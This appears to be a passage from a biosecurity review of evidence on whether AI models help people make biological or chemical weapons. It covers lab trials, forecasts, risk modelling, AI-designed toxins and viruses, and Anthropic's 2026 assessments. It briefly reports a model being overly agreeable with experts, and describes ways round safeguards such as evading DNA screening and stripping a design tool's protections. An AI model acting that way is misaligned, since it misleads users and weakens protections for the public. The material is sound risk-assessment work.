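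The trial is also relevant to Righetti's laboratory threshold, a ten-point rise in science graduates' success at making influenza virus. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the trial's core tasks ran from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes a ten-point rise. The comparison is loose, because the trial used an easier virus, a shorter period and less qualified people. But anyone who thinks mid-2025 models had already crossed the threshold would need to explain why there was no sign of it in this trial.

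In the control group, which had no AI, more than half the novices learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people had often thought required a teacher. Five completed all the core tasks with little more than search engines and YouTube. Pilot work had suggested that 59% of the group would manage cloning, but only 18% did. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

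The same few people tended to pass several tasks. Participants could attempt virus production only after they had kept cells alive, so the two rarest successes were cloning and virus production. If these successes had been independent, about two people in each group would have managed both, but at least five did in one group and at least four in the other. This is evidence that multiplying average success rates understates what the most capable attackers can do.

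### Why high test scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a review by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, compares the Active Site trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues. Turner regards them as the most rigorous attempts so far to assess AI and biological risk empirically. They came out in the same month and tested models of the same generation. One found a large benefit from AI and the other found hardly any, though the two findings could both be correct.

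Benchmark questions leave out much of what novices find hard, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements required.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge only partly explained the result, though many people had blamed it. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, starting with a step in the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA fitted together, and by what method.

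Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their final attempts, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The models had often given bad advice. The other 29 could possibly have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle, because it had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials. Many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

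If all 60 had received good advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right DNA were likely also more careful at the bench. Still, it shows how much of the failure in a laboratory task can come from mistakes made in planning.

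This sharpens the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' study, in which AI raised novices' average score on a DNA fragment design task from 17% to 78%. The two tasks differed, but both involve reasoning about which DNA sequences will join. Zhang's participants could program and had a single well-defined problem, while Active Site's were working on several experiments at once and often wrote poor prompts, which the models of the time handled badly. A trial measures how much a model helps its actual participants, including those who prompt it poorly, whereas a benchmark measures what the model can do when prompted well.

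### Whether the trial still applies

The most serious objection to relying on the Active Site trial is its date. METR counted four frontier models launched during the trial, and many more have been launched since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants and handled badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect that a new trial might find more uplift. Turner (2026), in his notes on OpenAI's latest safety report, describes tests in which a model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, something few people were attempting in mid-2025.

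This objection is strong because it identifies a specific cause of failure and shows that newer models have largely removed it. It doesn't show how large the effect would now be. Better advice about DNA would help with cloning, but 82% of the AI group also failed to produce the virus, even though Active Site had supplied the DNA for that task. Some of them never attempted it. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than any further argument about the old one, and it is affordable. METR estimates that the original cost $1.9 million, less than its figure for the LAB-Bench question set. Time is the harder problem, because setting up the trial took four people more than a year, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases.

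Another objection is that the participants, who had four hours of training, were not good at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might be the best way to get advice about them. A determined attacker could practise for months. METR adds that other people may build tools that make a model more useful than it was at release.

The trial's data give this objection only limited support. People who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The AI users' confidence in the models also fell between the second week and the eighth, while members of the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. However, heavy use is not the same as skilled use, and people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

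The harmless tasks could mislead in either direction. Active Site used a virus that can't replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. It supplied the laboratory, the materials and the DNA needed for virus production, and it never asked anyone to connect the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that extra work in secret, usually with a company's filters in the way. But an attacker could also work for longer than 156 hours, think about the problem at home and ask people for advice. On balance, the tasks were probably easier than making a dangerous virus, so the completion rates of 5% and 7% are likely to overestimate how many novices could make one in the same time. This tells us little about the ratio between the groups, because AI might help more with the parts that the trial left out, such as finding suppliers and planning a whole project.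 Planning trials suggest that AI does help with planning.

The last objection is that the trial should have studied experts, who can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, and who already have basic lab skills. The planning trials with PhD-level biologists found substantial gains, and the suspicious cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved trained scientists. But there seems to be no published trial of experts using AI in a wet lab.

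A trial with experts would be difficult to design. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and most would succeed at routine tasks anyway, so researchers would have to measure speed, cost or quality, or set unsolved problems. METR wants researchers to start designing such trials now, including trials of expert teams attempting something new. Until someone runs one, the best wet-lab evidence is about novices, who start furthest from being able to build a weapon.

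## Putting numbers on the risk, and how far to trust them

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe the steps that would lead to it, and each step could succeed in practice. To call it probable, we also need some idea of how often those steps succeed and how many people will try them.

Arguments about AI and weapons often start with one of these and end with another. For example, a model outscores virologists on a test, so it could help a novice make a virus, so sooner or later a novice will. The last step needs an estimate, and usually nobody has made one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about what AI executives fear in private, includes the line "the better the models get, the more likely unthinkable things will happen". That may be true, but even a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count as "more likely".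 People make the opposite mistake when they argue that no terrorist will ever cause a deadly epidemic because none has so far.

### What fifty quiet years can show

Suppose a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years. If its yearly chance were *p*, the chance of 50 years without one would be (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. We can therefore rule out a yearly chance above about 6% with 95% confidence. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years and gives nearly the same limit (3/50, or 6%).

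This is an upper limit, not an estimate. We would see 50 quiet years 86% of the time if the yearly chance were 0.3%, and 47% of the time if it were 1.5%. The record is compatible with both, although the second risk is five times the first. It would take 1,000 quiet years to bring the limit down to 0.3%.

Even the 6% figure holds only if conditions have stayed the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper bound on that risk, whereas most AI risks have little data of any kind. But if capable AI models changed the odds two years ago, only the last two years of the record are relevant, and two years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above 78%.

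### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

The historical record offers little evidence, so researchers ask people for estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various abilities by early 2026.

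| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove nearly all of the added risk, but they include requiring frontier models to stay closed and measures to stop users from getting around a model's refusals. The 0.4% forecast therefore doesn't apply to a world where anyone can download a highly capable model.

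The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could make live influenza, that would be a far greater change than a high score on a written test, yet the median risk given for the influenza scenario is slightly lower. The difference between 1.25% and 1.5% probably means nothing, and in both cases the experts were making a rough judgment that the risk would be several times higher.

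The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but the two groups do not always agree. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. For human extinction from such a pathogen, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. The experts' estimate was about four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and a hundred times for extinction, where there is even less evidence to narrow the disagreement.

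Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of 1.5% was conditional on AI reaching this milestone, but it may not be their estimate now. Someone who expects a milestone in 2032 will imagine it together with everything else AI can do by then. If it arrives seven years early, that may be partly because the test was easier than it looked.

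A later survey supports this more cautious reading. After the o3 result, the same institute asked a panel of 77 people about a very similar event, and their median estimate was still 0.3%. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that the median alone doesn't show.

### How forecasts of the Active Site trial turned out

The same panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists also predicted the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the panel's predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These predictions offer a rare chance to compare expert judgement about AI and biology with a result.

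| | Would complete the core tasks with the internet only | Would complete them with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated on both counts. The superforecasters came closest, the biosecurity experts were next, and the virologists were furthest off. People who do this work every day apparently forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

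The virologists look better if the question is how much AI helps. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial's own best estimate, after pooling all the tasks, was also about 1.3. (A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, and the estimate is very uncertain, so this is no triumph for the virologists. But it does show that "who forecast best" depends on which number one needs.)

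The errors also run in both directions. Forecasters in the first study predicted that AI would reach a test score more than five years later than it did, and those in the second expected too much from AI in the laboratory. Experts seem to underestimate how fast models improve on tests and overestimate how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work. A forecast of an epidemic depends on both, so we can't correct it just by marking it down.

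Sixty-five of the panel answered again after they learned the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk, which makes sense if novices are only some of the potential attackers and laboratory work is only one of the obstacles.

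They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures look low, given how much models have improved since the trial.

The trial also can't test the epidemic forecasts themselves. Being good at predicting whether 5% or 25% of students will finish a task doesn't show that someone can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%.

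### Building a risk model step by step

Instead of asking experts for one overall probability, a modeller can break the risk into parts and estimate each. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. For each scenario, write down the quantities that determine the harm: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
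3. Estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no AI.
4. Pick indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity changes when a model reaches a given score.
6. Combine everything by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of outcomes.

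Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime in July 2026. They used their own illustrative values instead of expert panels and left out the final simulation. They divided the $500 billion a year that cybercrime is thought to cost among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 billion a year.

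They then supposed that a company offered the public a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They assumed AI would add 5,000 ransomware attempts of this kind a year, an increase of 10%, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. At $4 million per success, that adds up to $12 billion a year. The 60% comes directly from a benchmark in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten tries. Across all ten kinds of attack, they calculated that AI would add $67.9 billion.

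The table shows how changing one assumption affects that total. The third row is calculated from the paper's formula, and the other rows are results reported in the paper.

| Change | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| The success rate against large companies is 8.4%, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
| Defenders' AI prevents 75% of the added harm from the commonest crimes | $30.7 billion |
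| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| The company publishes the model's weights | $135.8 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.32 billion |

The benchmark is the only direct measurement of AI in the model, but setting its score to zero still leaves almost three-quarters of the estimated harm. Most of that harm comes from an assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% more phishing, simple malware and similar crimes, and Anterola and colleagues chose those percentages themselves.

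The 8.4% is their alternative to the benchmark's 60% estimate of the success rate. They calculated it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which they took mostly from an earlier study of ransomware. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

Vetting customers, in the last row, has the largest estimated effect, cutting the harm about 200-fold, but the weakest support. The estimate depends on multipliers that the paper calls "uncited author priors", and nobody has measured how often criminals get through such checks.

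The calculation counts only the extra attempts and assumes AI doesn't make existing criminals more successful. If AI also raised their success rate against large companies from 50% to 60%, ransomware of this kind alone would cost another $20 billion.

The model also has little bearing on weapons of mass destruction. Almost all of its estimated $67.9 billion total comes from a large volume of ordinary crime. Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations contribute only about $10 million, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI-assisted newcomers almost always fail at them.

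They declined to produce a figure for biology. Cybercrime happens constantly, so data can eventually show that an estimate's inputs were wrong. For a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has observed the number of attempts, the success rate or the death toll. Righetti did calculate a figure for lone attackers, but had to build it from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar kinds of event.

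Even the structure of a biological model is open to argument. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages treats each stage as a single obstacle, but an attacker who fails to get material by one route may try another. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A model with only one route would understate the risk by nearly half.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods to nuclear safety. A 1975 study of American reactors broke a meltdown into component failures and estimated how likely each one was. This works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail, but no such list exists for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, although the EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling.

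### How 272 experts ranked the risks

A Delphi study asks experts for anonymous estimates, shows them each other's reasons, and lets them revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds of this in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. These five had the highest expected severity if organisations and governments took no new measures:

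1. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
2. Competitive races between developers or states
3. Weapons and cyberattacks
4. Concentration of power
5. False information

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the category of weapons and cyberattacks.

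These percentages are far higher than the epidemic forecasts, but "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A financial crash that killed no one would qualify. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. In another survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave an average estimate of 16.2% for the existential risk from AI, but the median was only 5%.

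The percentages in such a list can't be combined as if the risks were independent. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The real figure must be lower because the categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon could belong to both the first and the third), but nobody can work out how much lower from the published percentages. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The ranking is more useful because it suggests that a broad group of AI specialists, not only people who work on biosecurity, puts weapons near the top.

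The definition of harm matters just as much in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A headline saying experts think an AI disaster is "more likely than not" would therefore be accurate only for the smaller event. Forecasters mostly expected that event to come from faulty infrastructure software or cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

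### Whether rough numbers are better than adjectives

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Two readers could agree with that rating while one takes it to mean a yearly chance of one in a thousand and the other one in a hundred thousand. For an attack that kills a million people, the first chance means 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second means ten, so the readers could disagree about much of what follows from the rating.

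The main argument for numbers is that they make predictions easier to test. Murray and colleagues point out that it is very hard to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm, whereas a prediction of ten times the damage fails if the damage stays flat. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI company has published a comparable limit on the probability of a pandemic.

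*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* adds that companies can't really avoid estimates. A company that decides its safeguards make a risk acceptable has implicitly judged the probability and the harm, and outsiders can't examine that judgement unless the company writes it down.

Anterola and colleagues' model has weaknesses, but it shows how numbers let readers check a claim in a way that an adjective doesn't. Because they published every input, readers can see that the benchmark barely affects the result. Readers can also see that the baseline implies slightly more than one successful attack a year that does $10 billion of damage, and ask whether the history of cybercrime supports that.

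The case against numbers is that people remember the result and forget the inputs. A company could quote the $0.32 billion for vetted customers as evidence that its release is safe, and few people would look up the multipliers. Human biases can also distort the estimates that go into a model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a much-discussed threat. This could affect estimates for AI-made pandemics, which are widely discussed.

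Attackers and defenders also react to each other. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the SaferAI method, a critic argues that a very profitable attack will attract many more attackers, until the losses push defenders to improve. A respondent concedes that the models treat all their inputs as independent, but doubts that asking experts for a total would be better, because each expert might have a different scenario in mind without anyone noticing.

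Rare events with extreme outcomes are the hardest to estimate. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a man-made epidemic, and that 90% of such epidemics would kill 100,000 people, 9% would kill a million and 1% would kill 100 million. The expected toll is about 11,800 deaths a year, and 85% of it comes from the worst case, which happens on average once in 10,000 years. If only 0.1% of epidemics were that bad, the expected toll would fall to about 2,800. No experiment or historical record could show which figure is right, so even the first digit of 11,800 may be wrong.

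More opinions won't necessarily fix this, particularly if they come from language models. Murray and colleagues explore using language models in place of scarce experts, after checking the models against human answers. But in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. A panel of such models would look confident mainly because the models are similar to each other.

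The numbers are worth having as long as they come with their ranges and inputs and nobody treats them as measurements. They are most useful for finding out which conclusions hold when the inputs change. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public release stays above $10 billion a year whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, so the conclusion that public access to such a model could add billions in losses is fairly robust. Their estimate for vetted customers depends on guesses about the vetting, so it can't justify a release. For epidemics, the middle half of forecasters' answers runs from 0.005% to 1% a year, so a policy that makes sense only at one end of that range needs another argument in its favour.

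## Biological and chemical weapons designed with AI

The epidemic forecasts cover any pathogen that people might release, including ones that have existed for centuries. The strongest candidate for a new weapon is an agent designed by a computer, such as a new poison, protein or virus. Its novelty is hardly in doubt, so most of the argument is about realism. Someone still has to make the agent, test whether it works as the software predicted, and deliver it.

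People who warn about new weapons usually cite three demonstrations of AI design, along with mirror life, an organism that nobody has built.

| Case | What would be new | What researchers physically made |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules (2022) | The weapon, for some of the molecules | Nothing |
| Redesigned proteins (2025) | A way past a defence | Nothing |
| Virus genomes (2025) | The organism, which infects only bacteria | 16 working viruses |
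| Mirror life | The organism | No mirror organism |

None of these cases involves a new kind of attacker. Specialists did all the work, with the equipment and data of professional laboratories.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Drug companies use AI to search for molecules that might treat a disease, and they normally set it to avoid anything poisonous. For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) had such a system look for poisons instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents missing from its training data. Others were unfamiliar, and the system predicted that some of them would be more toxic than the known agents.

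The known nerve agents are the best evidence that the list was meaningful, because the system generated these real poisons without having seen them. But they don't show that the unfamiliar molecules are as deadly. The team made none of them and did not check whether a chemist could. A laboratory that made and tested ten a week would need 77 years to finish the list.

An attacker would need only one molecule that worked, but known nerve agents already work. Aum Shinrikyo had one, and its attack fell short because the cult never solved the problem of delivery. A longer list of poisons would not have helped. A new molecule would matter mainly if it got past a defence, such as the lists that suppliers and customs officers check. (The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, but a customs officer can't inspect intentions.)

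General language models now help with this kind of chemistry too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which seven PhD chemists planned with Claude Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. The model helped significantly, and the plans looked plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, two problems the model could not solve. It also made basic arithmetic errors and rarely went beyond the published literature unless users prompted it in specialised ways.

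### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and most of the large ones use software to compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence so that it looks different but might still have the same function, and software that searches for familiar sequences could fail to detect it.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software could detect AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. Working entirely on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 such proteins and ran them through four screening programs, some of which missed many variants. They kept the problem confidential for months while developers updated the software. After the updates, the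 programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

The weapons in this case are old toxins, so the risk isn't novel by Anthropic's definition. The method of evading the screening software was new, though, and realistic enough to justify fixing the software. It's less clear how much danger the method posed, because "most likely to work" was a computer's prediction. Changing a protein's sequence often damages its function, so a variant that escapes the software may be harmless, and nobody can tell without laboratory tests. An attacker would also have to produce a working toxin in quantity and deliver it. The older problem that many countries don't require DNA companies to screen orders may matter more, because a company that doesn't screen would miss even an unaltered sequence.

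Tests of general models on a similar problem are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 met all the criteria for two of ten pathogens in June, and Mythos 5.1 did so for only one in September. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the DNA would work in a living system.

### Virus genomes written by AI

In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models were trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text. The team built about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which is why doctors are interested in the method.

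Six months earlier, in March 2025, the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study of what biological design tools could do. It concluded that they could design fairly simple molecules, including toxins, and might help to change some properties of existing pathogens. It also concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

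The phage work made part of that conclusion outdated. AI can now write a working viral genome, and with a success rate of about 5%, a good laboratory can find a working design within a few dozen attempts. However, the team started from a natural phage with one of the smallest genomes known, about 5,400 letters long, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. A human virus also has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to another, and biologists have much less data on how a genome produces those abilities.

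The larger difference is that phage designs are easier to test. Phages grow quickly in dishes of harmless bacteria, so the team could build its designs and discard the ones that failed. Nobody can run the same experiment to learn whether a new virus spreads among people. An attacker would have to rely on predictions or animal tests, and the Academies' warning about missing data applies fully to those predictions.

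### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could consume them. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells, but they now recommended that nobody make them.

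If the warning is right, a mirror bacterium could do more harm than any weapon on the 1948 list, and the harm might be impossible to reverse. But AI did not create the idea, and biologists could eventually build such a bacterium without AI. AI might let them do it sooner. If it cut the work from 20 years to ten, for example, governments would have half as long to agree on a ban or prepare defences.

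In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require major advances and a lot of money. That estimate predates most of the AI progress described here, so it may be too long. But the main obstacles are physical. Someone would have to manufacture many kinds of mirror molecules and assemble them into a living cell, and software can do only part of that. Mirror bacteria would also be a strange weapon, because they would threaten the attacker's own side as much as the enemy. Careless research seems at least as likely as a deliberate attack to cause a disaster, so studying terrorists' motives does little to establish how large the risk is.

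### Agents that operate design tools

Until recently, biosecurity researchers assessed language models and design tools separately. Language models "raised the floor" by helping people with little training, and design tools "raised the ceiling" by helping experts make something more dangerous than they could before. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants in a June 2025 meeting still described the risk largely in these terms. Several also cautioned that the important abilities increasingly come from systems of connected tools, and that testing any single model would miss them.

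*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes three ways a general AI agent can affect the danger from biological design tools. It can operate a tool for someone who doesn't know how. It can modify a tool, including by removing its safeguards. In future, it might build a new tool for a harmful purpose. In a small test, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken one open tool's safeguards over a weekend, but the team judged the added danger low because better tools were already public.

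The most immediate change is that an AI agent might let a novice obtain designs that used to require a computational biologist. This would introduce new actors even without new designs, though novices would still face the same difficulties in the laboratory. Experts can work faster with an agent because it can try and compare many more designs than a person could.

Data may limit the use of AI to design biological weapons more than programming does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021. The public database it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If designing new weapons requires similarly expensive data on how pathogens behave, an AI agent can't supply that data by writing excellent code. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong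 bottleneck, but they don't rule out that some narrow and dangerous tasks need only a little of it. Agents could also gather results now scattered across published papers.

Safety testing can still miss dangers that require both a general AI model and a biological design tool, because testing is split between the developers of each. Over 100 researchers have endorsed testing biological tools for security risks before release, but developers did so in fewer than 2.5% of releases. Companies that make general models test whether those models can use design tools, but Righetti and colleagues found little sign that the companies systematically test whether a model could modify or build one.

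### Anthropic's findings, February to November 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on whether general models can help create novel weapons. A model meets the company's CB-2 threshold, roughly, if it could replace a world-leading specialist. In every assessment from February to November 2026, Anthropic found that its best model could not, but the company became much less sure of this over that period.

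In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced teams produce a novel weapon. The model scored 61.5% on a set of hard problems in biological data analysis, slightly above the human baseline of 57.3%. But experts who questioned it over two days found that it summarised research quickly but seldom offered original ideas. They also found it overconfident and too inclined to agree with them. Anthropic had left some dangerous material out of the training data, but acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker who stole the model might be able to undo this precaution by retraining it.

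By June the evidence was mixed. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than the earlier ones. The strongest sign of specialist ability came from a planning exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with the model and a partner who was expert at using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than every specialist team. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

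Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. The exercise can't show how much it made up for, because every team had the model and nobody measured the specialists' advantage without it. The model may have erased a large advantage, or the advantage may have been small on this task to begin with. There were also so few teams that, if both kinds were equally good, the non-specialists would still take the top two places by luck one time in five.

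A computer-based test gave firmer evidence. Mythos 5 was given unpublished data on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and had to predict how well other sequences would perform and design better ones. Its predictions scored high enough to rank in the top tenth of 57 human specialists. People used to associate this sort of work with specialised design tools, but Mythos 5 is a general model and did it by writing its own analysis programs.

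Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. All five teams settled on the same broad class of agent, which suggests that the model mostly led them to familiar ideas. Experts found that the model favoured complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes carried out a request even after detecting a flaw in it.

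In May, between the two verdicts, Anthropic changed the threshold's wording from giving significant help to replacing specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records, but it may have affected the June verdict. Anthropic said that month that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team's work on a novel biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds close to significant help. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which set a higher bar for damage, but the February and June verdicts of "not crossed" were based on different criteria.

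Anthropic acted as though the distinction mattered little. It released the model publicly as Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology, and offered the unfiltered version only to vetted users. In August it cut the number of biology questions the filters blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). But filters offer little protection against theft. Anthropic thought a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of stealing the unfiltered model, although it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority. This makes the safeguards much less reassuring, because a state could also pay for the rest of a novel weapons programme.

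Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 5 below the threshold in July. Mythos 5.1 followed in September with modest gains. Biology experts rated its help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for insights that only a few people in the world could provide. Anthropic also repeated the rice exercise with two specialist teams and three others. The specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

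The latest release, Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with filters for the public and fuller access for approved biomedical organisations. The system card again puts the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's account of a new planning exercise. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The June estimates were much higher, but they came from a different task. In the phage part of the exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without AI. However, a team with a phage expert wrote the best report, and no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

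Other companies' published ratings deal mainly with known weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, when it released ChatGPT agent. The following month, Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons. Both decisions are more than a year old, and neither established that AI could design a new weapon. SecureBio's more recent tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found no distinct jump in ability.

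### Whether "not crossed" describes the model or the tests

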